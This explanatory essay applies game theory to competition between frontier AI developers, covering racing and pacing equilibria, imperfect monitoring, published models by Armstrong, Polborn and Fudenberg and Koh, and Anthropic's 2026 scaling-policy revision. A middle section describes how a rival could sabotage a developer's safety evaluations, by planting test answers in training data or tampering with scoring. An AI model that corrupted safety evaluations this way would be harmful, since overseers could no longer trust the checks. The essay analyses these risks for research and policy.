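# Cooperation and sabotage among competing AI developers under imperfect observability

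## Two rival developers and what each can see of the other

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and each sets its pace partly by guessing what the others will do. These rivals can hold back together, exchange knowledge, race, or damage one another's work. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out which of these to expect. The answer depends on what each side stands to gain, how bad a shared disaster would be, and how well each side can see what the other is doing.

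The heads of two such companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, discussed this publicly at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause, and he answered, "I think so" (Nonzero, *Which AI Titan should you root for?*). Amodei spoke on a different panel on 20 January (Digital Watch, *The Day After AGI*, 2026). He said of a slower pace, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world" (Transformer, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*). He also thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

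*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with these quotations and concludes that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. The transcript published by the World Economic Forum slightly qualifies this, because the unenforceable agreement Amodei described was with "geopolitical adversaries", meaning mainly China. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips there, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident the two of them could work it out. By September 2026 he was calling on the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. It is harder to know what any of them would do once a rival had actually slowed down.

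### Players, moves and payoffs

Each of two rival developers can *race*, building capabilities at full speed whatever the risk, or *abstain*, holding back. *Pacing*, the kind of restraint Amodei has in mind, means limiting capabilities to the level that safety work can support. A developer can also *share* knowledge with its rival, such as a method for making models safer, or *sabotage* the rival's work.

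A payoff is a number that combines everything that makes an outcome good or bad for one player: profit, standing against the rival, and the player's own losses in any disaster. When the outcome depends on chance, the payoff is an average weighted by probability. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the definition doesn't determine which shop they will choose. An equilibrium can also be bad for every player.

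Much of this literature, including the work of Roussel and colleagues, is about states. The arithmetic also applies to companies, but the payoffs may differ because a company that loses the lead usually stays in business, while a state may fear for its survival.

### Two games that differ in one number

In both games below, each developer chooses either to hold back or to race, without seeing the other's choice. The games differ only in the payoff to a developer that races while the other holds back.

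| What the developers do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each |
| One races, one holds back | 5 to the racer, 0 to the other | 3 to the racer, 0 to the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back if its rival holds back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way (it *dominates*, in game theory terms), so both developers race and get 1 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. This is the only equilibrium. Trust doesn't change the outcome, because even a developer certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing.

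If the lone racer's payoff falls to 3, each developer does best by matching its rival, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual racing. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint yields 4p on average and racing yields 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is therefore at least as good when p ≥ 1/2. For any other lone-racer payoff T below 4, the same calculation gives p ≥ 1/(5 − T). This threshold is one-third when T is 2 and two-thirds when T is 3.5. As T approaches 4, a developer must be nearly certain that its rival will hold back for restraint to be as good as racing.

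The risk of disaster could lower the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 3. Suppose that winning alone is worth 6, that a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, and that the other payoffs stay the same. Racing alone is then worth 5 if the chance of disaster is one in six, and 3 if it is one in two. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a problem of trust at one in three. Roussel and colleagues find the same dependence in a richer model of two states. In their model, the cost of losing control of a superintelligent system, the gap between the rivals and the size of the winner's advantage together determine whether the states face a contest that contains the prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust.

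People disagree about which game describes AI. *Transformer* called the executives' predicament a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the same view to those who favour racing, and rejects it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that two states racing towards superintelligence face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, because the race threatens both with war and loss of control. The Davos remarks, which express a wish for a joint pause, are compatible with either game, because even in a prisoner's dilemma both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The games differ in what a developer would do if its rivals had already stopped, since it would keep racing only in a prisoner's dilemma. Chang's question came close to this case, but it was about advocating a pause rather than pausing.

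Both camps also tend to overlook the possibility that a developer has no interest in a joint slowdown. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of 2.4 for acting unsafely alone, 2 each for both acting unsafely, 1 each for both acting safely and 0.6 for acting safely alone. Game theorists call this *Deadlock*, and it poses no dilemma in a single round because two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. A dilemma appears only when risk accumulates over the whole race. Two players who are always safe then expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding a private disaster. Safe play is better once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%. A developer that thinks its own risk is below the equivalent threshold for its situation has no reason to want a joint slowdown or to keep to one.

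If the assurance game is the right one, the practical problem is to raise p. Katzke and Futerman distinguish commitments, which change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing racing, from verification, which lets each side check that the other is holding back without changing the payoffs. They add that verification can be far from perfect and still be enough, since the probability a state needs falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for the lone racer, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for the player left behind (two cells of their printed matrix look transposed, so this is the order their text requires). With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile at p ≥ 1/9. This low threshold depends on the assumption that racing alone is worth hardly more than racing together.

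### Repetition and the threat of retaliation

Developers choose repeatedly, which makes restraint possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round, so a patient player has a δ close to 1. A player using a *trigger strategy* cooperates until it observes a breach, then withdraws cooperation. In the harshest version, the players race forever after the first breach.

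With the payoffs in the table, a developer that cooperates gets 4 every round. One that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, a discounted average of 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 5 − 4δ. Cooperation holds if 4 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ 1/4. So even a fairly impatient developer would cooperate, provided that its rival notices a defection by the next round. If the rival needs k rounds to notice, the defector gets 5 in each of them and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/4. A lag of two rounds raises the minimum δ to 1/2, and a lag of four raises it to about 0.71. Fudenberg and Koh use the same logic in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where the prospect of a future race can keep firms from racing now.

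The threat of retaliation can deter a breach only if there is a later round in which to retaliate. The case for racing that Katzke and Futerman criticise assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. If so, the breach that matters most is also the last move, because the loser can no longer retaliate. The threat works best against breaches that give a modest lead and that a rival can detect before the lead grows.

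### Seeing the same signal, or different ones

The calculations so far assume that each developer is certain to see a breach, though late. In practice monitoring is *imperfect*, meaning that players see one another's actions late, in part or with error. Economists then ask whether the players see the same thing.

Under *public monitoring* both see the same noisy signal, such as a report from an inspector whom both accept. Suppose that the inspector raises an alarm with probability b in a round when somebody has raced, and with probability f in a round when nobody has, and that both developers race for ever after the first alarm. The average value V of staying in the arrangement satisfies

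V = 4(1 − δ) + δ[(1 − f)V + f],

while a developer that races for one round gets

5(1 − δ) + δ[(1 − b)V + b].

Restraint holds if δ ≥ 1/(1 + 3b − 4f), where b is the probability that the inspector catches a breach and f is the probability of a false alarm in a given round. With a perfect inspector (b = 1, f = 0), the threshold is 1/4, as before. With an inspector that catches half of all breaches and raises a false alarm in one round out of ten, it rises to about 0.48. If b is no more than a third larger than f, restraint fails however patient the developers are.

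False alarms also hurt developers that never cheat. With δ at 0.9 and f at 0.1, two such developers average about 2.6 a round instead of 4, because a mistaken report eventually sets off a race. They could agree to race for only a few rounds before returning to restraint, which would waste less but also deter cheating less.

Under *private monitoring* each developer sees only its own signal, such as a rumour from a new recruit or something odd in its server logs. This is much worse for cooperation than noise in a signal both can see. After a public alarm, both know the arrangement is over and stop cooperating at the same time. A developer with a private alarm does not know whether its rival saw anything. If both were holding back, the alarm was probably a mistake, and acting on it would look to the rival like an unprovoked breach. But if nobody acts on private alarms, cheating goes unpunished.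 In *Racing to Ruin* each firm learns of the other's decision to stop only after a random delay, so a firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news has not yet arrived.

The two kinds of monitoring are not sharply distinct. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that different receivers can interpret the same public signal differently. A published safety report might reassure one rival and strike another as marketing. Although both have read the same report, neither can be sure what the other now believes, and a shared trigger requires them to be sure.

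### Safety evaluations, and how a rival might corrupt them

A developer also has to observe its own model, because whether racing alone is worth 5 or 3 depends partly on how dangerous that model is. It relies on *safety evaluations*, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies and help the developer decide on training, safeguards or release. In a simple design, staff give the model a batch of tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and compare its score with a threshold they chose beforehand. If the score is above the threshold, the developer strengthens safeguards or delays release; if it is below, the developer can go ahead with release.

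Such tests go wrong without anybody's help. *Sabotage of an evaluation* is a deliberate act by a rival that makes a developer's safety evaluation less accurate, and it can push the result in either direction:

- *False-alarm sabotage* makes a safe model look dangerous and so delays the developer that built it. A saboteur might plant the answers to a hacking test in text on which the victim trains its model, which would then appear more capable than it is.
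- *False-reassurance sabotage* makes a dangerous model look safe, so that the victim releases it. Tampering with the scoring so that successful attacks count as failures would have this effect.

The saboteur changes which of the two games the victim believes it is playing. A developer that wrongly puts the lone racer's payoff at 3 may hold back when it would otherwise have raced, and one that wrongly puts it at 5 will race when it might have held back. A false alarm delays the victim and mostly harms the victim alone. False reassurance lets a dangerous model be released, which exposes the saboteur to some of the risk along with any gain.

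### Capability, compliance, sabotage and its author

"Observability" can mean at least four things in this setting, and a developer might have one of them without the others.

*Capability* is how good the rival's models are. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but the rival may have had a stronger one internally for some time. Fudenberg and Koh call the delay before others can see the stronger model the *deployment lag*. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain.

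*Compliance* is whether the rival is keeping a promise, and capability is a poor guide to it. A developer may improve quickly through a clever idea while keeping every term of an agreement, or break the terms and gain no capability. Its own assurances are weak evidence. Rosenstock judges such signals by how easily a company could fake them and how much it must give up to send them, and a statement of good intentions at a conference ranks low by that standard. Inspection would tell a rival more, but monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose what the inspected party needs to keep secret, a problem Katzke and Futerman take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about monitoring superintelligence projects, because the data centres are too large to hide, but a rival has no such visible evidence of how carefully a company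 tests its models.

*Detection* means noticing that sabotage has occurred. A corrupted evaluation still yields a score, as a sound one does, so the victim may never suspect anything or may attribute an odd result to a bug.

*Attribution* means establishing who caused the damage and whether they did it on purpose. Even with only two developers, the victim can't assume the other is responsible, since a criminal, a foreign government, a disgruntled employee or an accident might have caused the same damage. A trigger strategy against sabotage needs attribution as well as detection, because a developer that retaliates after detection alone risks ending its cooperation with a rival that did nothing.

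## The view that competition makes both developers cut safety

Two developers can end up releasing dangerous models even if neither interferes with the other's work. Precautions take time and computing power, and if the first to finish takes most of the reward, each has a reason to take fewer precautions than it would like. Developers that are neither greedy nor careless may still race, even if they fear a disaster and know that racing makes one more likely.

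### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave this argument a form that economists still cite. It was first a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal version appeared in 2016. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, and no other team finishes. If the winner's safety level is s, the AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

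A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, differences in skill matter far more than anything a team could gain by skipping precautions.

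Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (Armstrong and colleagues think this is fairly realistic, since developers know their resources but not how hard the problem is.) All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the cut gains it ε·se/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

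s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if µ is at least en. Two bitter rivals (e = 1) with µ = 1 therefore choose s = 1/2 and face an even chance of disaster. Each expects a payoff of 1/4. At full safety each would still win half the time and would expect 1/2.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams know they are probably behind, so they take more risks than strong teams.

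If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety Δ below the leader's level, s, and its project would then succeed with probability s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the runner-up won't try to overtake, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow.

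### How knowing more can make the race worse

Putting numbers into the three formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

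The danger is lowest in every row when teams know nothing, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds generally. A team that can see a rival just behind it takes fewer precautions than a team that knows nothing and plans for an average race. In the first row, making private knowledge public raises the danger from 33% to 42%.

The last row shows the opposite result because, when enmity is low, the runner-up doesn't much mind losing. Even a modest lead then lets the leader be fully safe, and it helps if both sides can see that lead. This advantage disappears at higher values of µ, because a dangerous win under public information requires only that the top two teams be close, while under private information it requires every team to be weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as µ grows.

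This need not conflict with the usual view that rivals cooperate better when they can see each other, because the information here is about capability rather than compliance. Teams in this model cannot promise restraint, so there is no promise for better information to support. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy may hinder the trust an agreement needs. Later work, such as *Information Hazards in AI Races*, returns to the question with actors who divide resources between performance and safety.

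### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

No outcome in that model is worth less than 0, so a team never regrets entering the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race that firms can regret entering. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

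A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the risk of doom outweighs the prize, but firms keep racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Suppose, for illustration, that safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and 0 to the loser, that doom is worth −20 to each firm, and that the chance of doom is 40% whoever wins. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Two racing firms with equal chances of winning each expect 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5. If one dropped out while the other continued, it would expect −0.4 × 20 = −8, so each firm stays in the race.

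The expected loss from doom is 8 in both cases, so making doom worse wouldn't change the decision. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives this "cancellation effect" in a model where two players choose when to deploy. He calls the conditions under which they deploy despite expecting to lose by it the "suicide region". The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected outcome gets worse while the incentive to go first stays the same.

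I would stop well short of concluding that fear of disaster never matters, and the invented numbers show why.

If the rival stopped, a firm would get −2 by carrying on alone and 0 by stopping too, so it would stop. This makes the game an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Tan's players don't both stop because his model starts with the race under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide whether to cooperate before the race starts, and a large enough shared danger makes mutual restraint stable.

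The cancellation also requires the chance of doom to stay at 40% when one firm leaves. With less competition, the remaining firm has less reason to hurry, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that fewer firms make for a safer race also suggests that the chance would fall. A firm would be better off leaving only if its withdrawal cut the chance below 25%, because it would then expect better than −5.

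### Why the laxer developer sets the standard

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a similar result in a different way. He opens with the example of Manhattan Project physicists who feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody knew for certain whether there was a threshold or where it was.

In his model each player i chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, a level x_i. If any player goes past an unknown critical level, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The chance of this is F(x_max), where x_max is the loosest choice anybody makes. If there is no catastrophe, player i wins with probability

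x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α).

The winner gets π and the others get 0, while a catastrophe gives everyone −1. The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. Against a single rival, a developer whose technology is 10% stronger wins about 57% of the time when α is 3, and about 95% when α is 30.

If one developer is stricter than the other, it can loosen its restrictions to its rival's level without adding any risk, because the rival's choice already determines the risk. Any such loosening improves its chance of winning, so it loosens them until they match its rival's. In any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody chooses at random), all players therefore have equal restrictions, even if one cares much less about winning than the other.

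Once both developers are at the same level of safety, the one that values winning more is more tempted to cut further, so its preferences alone determine which shared levels can last. Complete recklessness by both is always an equilibrium, because a developer's own caution protects nobody if its rival has dropped every restriction.

Polborn works out an example in which risk rises in proportion to x. If an equilibrium short of complete recklessness exists, the chance of catastrophe in the safest one is

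1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)].

If π is 0.1, the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe. Two developers then run a 7% risk of catastrophe when α is 3 and a 42% risk when α is 30. At the higher risk, each developer's expected payoff is about −0.39, but it would have been almost 0.05 if both had kept the risk close to zero.

With five developers, the risks fall to about 4% and 32%, because loosening safety slightly is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the developer that causes it. Polborn and his co-authors found the opposite in 2026, when they modeled firms sharing a fixed pool of resources. This conflict is a reason for caution about using these models to decide whether AI companies should merge.

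### One choice, no reply and a single prize

In Armstrong and colleagues' model and Polborn's main model, each developer chooses its precautions once, without seeing the other's choice. Real developers choose again for every AI model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts, but teams that can respond to cuts could also respond to improvements.

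Polborn notes that if players move in turn, only the best of his equilibria remains, since they no longer risk settling on a worse one by mistake. Moving in turn therefore rules out complete recklessness wherever a safer equilibrium exists, but it doesn't reduce the 42% risk in his example, which already comes from the best equilibrium.

It is harder to say how far a rival would respond to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that they slow down only part of the way. His model has three labs and covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if the labs race and would last 69 months under a common rule on research.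 Restraint by one lab achieves much less than that rule. But Gan's labs fix their research share for the whole period, so they cannot punish or reward each other along the way. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can respond to each other and stop.

The size of the winner's advantage matters at least as much. Tan assumes that whoever arrives second gets roughly nothing, which is a strong assumption for companies because a software firm in second place usually keeps some customers. If the loser in the invented example kept 4 instead of 0, staying in the race would gain a firm 1.8 instead of 3. A smaller fall in the danger would then make leaving worthwhile. Tan proposes closing the suicide region by sharing the prize and making developers liable for damage. *Against racing to AGI* also questions the size of the prize, and adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

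Gan tries to measure how much of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule comes from the contest for the prize. The other cause is that each lab bears only part of the risk it adds. When racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap. When that chance is 25%, it closes 69%. The shares drop to 65% and 44% when he averages over the order in which he removes the two causes.

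These figures warrant some caution. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. Impatience and unshared risk explained less than a tenth of the pressure required, so Gan attributed the rest to the contest. If overconfidence or pressure from investors also makes labs hurry, the contest's share includes that effect. The 75% is itself a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

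Armstrong's scoring rule, c − s, also assumes that every precaution only hurts a team's chances of winning. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams would have some incentive to be safe because their systems must be effective in the real world. This is plausible for work that makes a model follow instructions reliably, which customers will pay for, but less so for a long evaluation before release or a pause.

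### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk that dates from 2023. The change gives some evidence of how a developer behaves under competitive pressure. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

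Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a TIME report, says the company instead promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts and to delay development only under certain conditions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously.

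Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace and the careful ones would no longer be able to study safety. This is close to Polborn's reasoning about the stricter player, which falls behind by being cautious and does little to reduce the shared risk. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen and said it wanted to prepare for it.

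Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition when it announced the policy. It said that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and safeguards that a single company might be unable to build, such as a security standard that a RAND report called "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would also have trouble with ambiguous tests and unattainable security, so the episode is only partly evidence that competition erodes safety.

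Critical coverage treated the change as a retreat. PC Gamer's headline, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was typical, and Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* described a weakening of one of the company's central pledges. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, disputes how binding the pledge had ever been. It points out that earlier versions of the policy already warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones.

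That defence answers the charge of a broken promise, but it weakens the case that the pledge would slow rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down only in response to a credible commitment, and a pledge that a company can revise once rivals pull ahead gives them little reason to.

Anthropic has promised to follow its recommendations for the whole industry when it can be "confident" that other relevant developers are doing the same, and the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to keep such a promise. Anthropic is in effect claiming to be in an assurance game, and that claim will remain untested until its rivals hold back and Anthropic can see that they have.

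## The view that fear of a shared disaster lets rivals hold back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that watch each other continuously and can speed up or slow down at any moment, unlike the developers in Armstrong's and Polborn's models. The firms care only about profit, but they can hold back together indefinitely if they think a disaster is likely enough.

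### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past development. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Risk depends only on the more capable firm. There is no danger while its capability is at or below the threshold, but above the threshold a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet, and it may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. A firm paces when it stays at the threshold by developing at speed g.

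A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. Since α is larger than β, equal progress by both firms raises both profits. Development costs nothing, so the risk of disaster is the firms' only reason to slow down.

If the hazard above the threshold is constant, a firm's value per unit of its current profit is

1 / (discount rate + hazard − growth rate of profit).

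Suppose that α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate is 3 and g is 0.5. (The unit of time is arbitrary. For firms that discount at 10% a year, one unit is 30 years, and a hazard of 0.9 is 3% a year.) If both firms pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 with no hazard, and each firm is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400. If both race, their profits grow at 1, and each firm is worth 1/(2 + hazard).

The table also gives the value of racing or pacing alone. It assumes that the firms start level on the threshold, pick a speed and keep it forever.

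| Hazard | Both pace | Race alone | Both race | Pace alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.303 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 |

As the hazard rises, the game changes from Deadlock at 0.3 to a prisoner's dilemma at 0.9 and an assurance game at 1.2.

### Where the two cutoffs come from

Real firms can change speed, and Fudenberg and Koh's Theorem 1 covers that case. It has two cutoffs:

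- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here, racing in every situation is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has two level firms pacing forever.
- If the hazard is between 0.5 and (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 here, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above 1.0, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing in every situation is not.

The theorem covers Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the two capabilities and the safety threshold, and is the firm's best choice in every situation that could arise. If the hazard grows with distance, the cutoffs apply to the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

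The lower cutoff comes from comparing a joint race with joint pacing. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's profit growth and exposes both to the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than the added growth, both prefer the race. Neither can hold the other to a slower pace, because a firm that races alone faces the same risk as in a joint race and earns at least as much.

The upper cutoff is based on what a firm at the frontier gains by racing if its rival's behaviour stays the same. That gain is (1 − g)α, which is larger than if the rival also sped up, because the rival's extra progress would take part of it away. Suppose a firm on the threshold has a lead of 0.1 over a rival that always races. It could race at once, or pace until the rival catches up and then race. At a hazard of 0.9, racing at once is worth 0.345 and pacing first is worth 0.340, so the leader races. At a hazard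 of 1.2, racing at once is worth 0.313 and pacing first is worth 0.322, so the leader paces, and racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

Only a leader can reduce the risk by slowing down alone. If two firms are level and one slows down, the other is still at the frontier. This limits the result for high hazards. The theorem rules out one reckless plan, but it doesn't show that every remaining equilibrium is safe.

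Between the cutoffs, restraint depends on how the rival responds. At a hazard of 0.9, racing alone would be worth 0.417 if the rival kept pacing, more than the 0.400 from pacing together. But under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that falls behind races to catch up, so racing forever is worth only about 0.345. A leader's decision to slow down also depends on what it expects the rival to do. With the same lead of 0.1, pacing until the rival catches up is worth 0.370 if the rival then paces too, but 0.340 if it keeps racing.

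### Racing as a punishment

The firms can also sustain pacing with a trigger strategy, under which they race permanently after any breach. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the condition for this to work is that each firm values joint pacing at least as highly as joint racing at every level of capability they will reach (Fudenberg and Koh, Proposition 3). The two firms can have quite different profits.

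Below the limit on the hazard, the threat to race is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. A harsher threat wouldn't be credible, because no equilibrium leaves either firm worse off than mutual racing does. At a hazard of 0.9, a breach replaces mutual pacing, worth 0.400 to each firm, with mutual racing, worth 0.345, and that loss deters it. At 0.3, mutual racing is worth 0.435, so the threat deters nobody. Above 1.0, the threat may no longer be credible, but the firms don't need it, because racing alone is worth less than pacing even if the rival never responds.

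Arrangements other than permanent pacing are harder to rule out at low hazards. Fudenberg and Koh show that perpetual racing is the only possible outcome if the firms are also impatient enough, but in this example, the discount rate would have to be above 4.7 at a hazard of 0.3.

Cooperation between the firms need not be safe, either, because profit-seeking firms that trust each other completely might choose to run risks that outsiders would reject. Under Proposition 2, very patient firms facing a constant hazard between the two cutoffs can both earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing. This requires the discount rate and the hazard to add up to less than α, and the firms in the example are too impatient to meet that condition.

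Pacing is easier when the hazard is higher or safety progresses faster, according to Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 1. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.3. Patience helps only where the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

The firms also have to start holding back early enough. In this model a pause doesn't make existing systems less capable, so firms already above the threshold remain in danger until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.9, level firms will accept that wait only if they are no more than about 0.06 above the threshold. The pause then lasts about 0.12 units of time, or nearly four years for firms that discount at 10% a year. Beyond that point, the firms race even under the pacing strategy.

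### How far firms go when stopping is final

In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm decide only when to stop. A firm that stops can't restart, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. This fits a disaster in which a company loses control of a model during training. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that danger continues during a pause, which seems to better fit the theft or misuse of an existing model.

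If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the frontier always stops advancing somewhere between two points. The lower point is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never moved beyond its starting level. The upper point is where a firm would stop if it assumed at every step that its rival would advance no further. This is the most optimistic assumption a firm can make about its competitive position, so if it would stop even then, the risk of continuing outweighs any possible gain.

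The upper limit follows from working backwards. At that limit, a firm left to develop alone would choose to stop. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. Both prefer that to going on, so they can stop without an agreement. The lower limit depends on the assumption that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional return on a firm's own progress. Under that assumption, the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

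One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how much competition can matter. Each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology, and the size of the share depends on which firm is ahead. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially at a rate of 0.4. When the firms are level, further development raises profit at a rate of 0.8, so the upper limit comes when the hazard reaches 0.8, after 3.47 units of time. The monopolist stops after 1.91. If the firms always split the prize evenly, both limits fall to 1.01.

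Fudenberg and Koh's example, which uses invented parameters, shows that firms can observe each other perfectly and stop voluntarily but still run an enormous risk of disaster first. The chance of a disaster before the frontier reaches 3.47 is 78%, compared with 44% at the monopolist's stopping point and 22% when the firms always split the prize evenly. More intense rivalry between level firms raises the upper limit, while a higher hazard lowers both limits.

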